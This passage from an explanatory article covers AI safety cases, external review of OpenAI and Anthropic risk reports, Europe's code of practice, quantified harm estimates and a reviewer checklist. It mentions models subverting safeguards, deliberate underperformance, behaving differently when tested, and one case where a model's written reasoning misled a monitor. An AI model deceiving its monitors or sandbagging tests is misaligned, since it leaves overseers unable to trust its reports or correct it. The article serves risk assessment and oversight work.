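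OpenAI now also uses *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. The developer starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The coding company might claim that the agent will cause at most 20 level 2 deletions a month. It would support this with the sandbox rate, the evidence that the rate carries over, the forecast of use, and the monitor's record. If a reviewer rejects one of these, everyone can see which part of the argument fails.

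OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. The guidelines OpenAI published in September cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

Outside assessors are beginning to check such arguments. At OpenAI, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months testing four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't tried it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that none of the four organisations involved will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Those commitments include any release limits the company sets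 for itself.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic divides its argument about sabotage into claims, including that its tests found no dangerous, coherent goals and that the model couldn't have undermined those tests. According to Business Standard, the company also wants parallel arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as ones based on monitoring after release. A second argument adds a lot only if it would fail for different reasons than the first. One mistake can defeat both, as when Mythos 5's written reasoning misled the monitor about whether the model's targets were real.

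Outside review of these reports has been uneven. Anthropic published its 2025 pilot with two reviews and acknowledged some remaining disagreements. METR drew on internal evidence shared by Anthropic for its review of the February report, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The August report lowered the verdict Anthropic had given itself in February. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi praises the August report for estimating both the absolute risk and the risk Anthropic adds to what other companies already cause, but notes that the trust entitled to request an external review didn't request one.

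Companies that sign the safety chapter of Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale risk from the most capable models). They may express the estimate as a number, a distribution, a risk matrix or in words. Their tests should give the model tools and surrounding software like those in its expected use, and should guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They should also include a safety margin that takes into account, for example, how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, which is hard to do if a company has never scored its forecasts.

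### Do the numbers help?

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that AI developers need quantified estimates because current assessments often rest on unstated assumptions. An analyst has to state those assumptions to calculate a number. Two people who disagree about whether an agent is "acceptably safe" can find the reason more easily if each gives an estimate. If one expects 10 deletions a month and the other 50, they can compare their shares, rates and discounts to see where they differ. Everyone can also see when a numerical forecast was wrong, which is rarely true of a rating of "low risk".

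The argument against such estimates is that the method was developed for machines with separate parts. An engineer can calculate how often a power network fails from the failure rates of its transformers and breakers. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that nobody can divide a modern AI model in this way, and that a model may discover ways to fail that its assessors never considered. A figure such as 5.3 per 100,000 therefore looks as well founded as a reactor's failure rate, even though half of it may rest on a guessed discount. Managers may remember the figure but forget that it depends on a guess. A company that wants to release a model can also reach an acceptable figure by adjusting each doubtful input slightly in its favour.

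Their own answer is to use bands an order of magnitude wide and weigh them together with other evidence. Wide bands avoid false precision, but they don't correct for inputs chosen to favour a particular result, which can move an estimate by a whole band. A more useful safeguard is to repeat the calculation with the least favourable defensible inputs. When the company did this in the first table, level 1 deletions stayed within their limit, so the exact rate didn't matter. Level 2 deletions exceeded theirs, and the company learned that its decision depended on how well the sandbox results carry over. The table also showed that the sandbox number was useless for level 3. The objection is strongest for catastrophic harms that haven't occurred in any run, because a single figure for them would mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions.

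### A checklist for reviewers

1. Does a written rule define the harm, and did the developer fix it before the runs? In advice on safety tests that Business Standard reported in November 2026, Anthropic recommends failing a model if any response in a conversation is inappropriate, so check whether the rule covers whole episodes.
2. Are the model, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards the ones that users will get?
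3. Where do the scenario shares come from, and which real situations does the sandbox lack?
4. How many harms did the grader miss, and who checked?
5. How many independent scenarios are behind the number of episodes?
6. Could the model tell that it was in a test, and did the harm rate change when the developer varied the signs?
7. What discount did the developer apply, when did it choose it, and how accurate were its earlier forecasts?
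8. Did it set the limits before seeing the results, with a separate one for catastrophic harm?
9. Does the decision change under the least favourable defensible inputs?
10. What will trigger a halt, who can order it, and what has to happen before a restart?
11. When will the developer publish the real rate next to the forecast?
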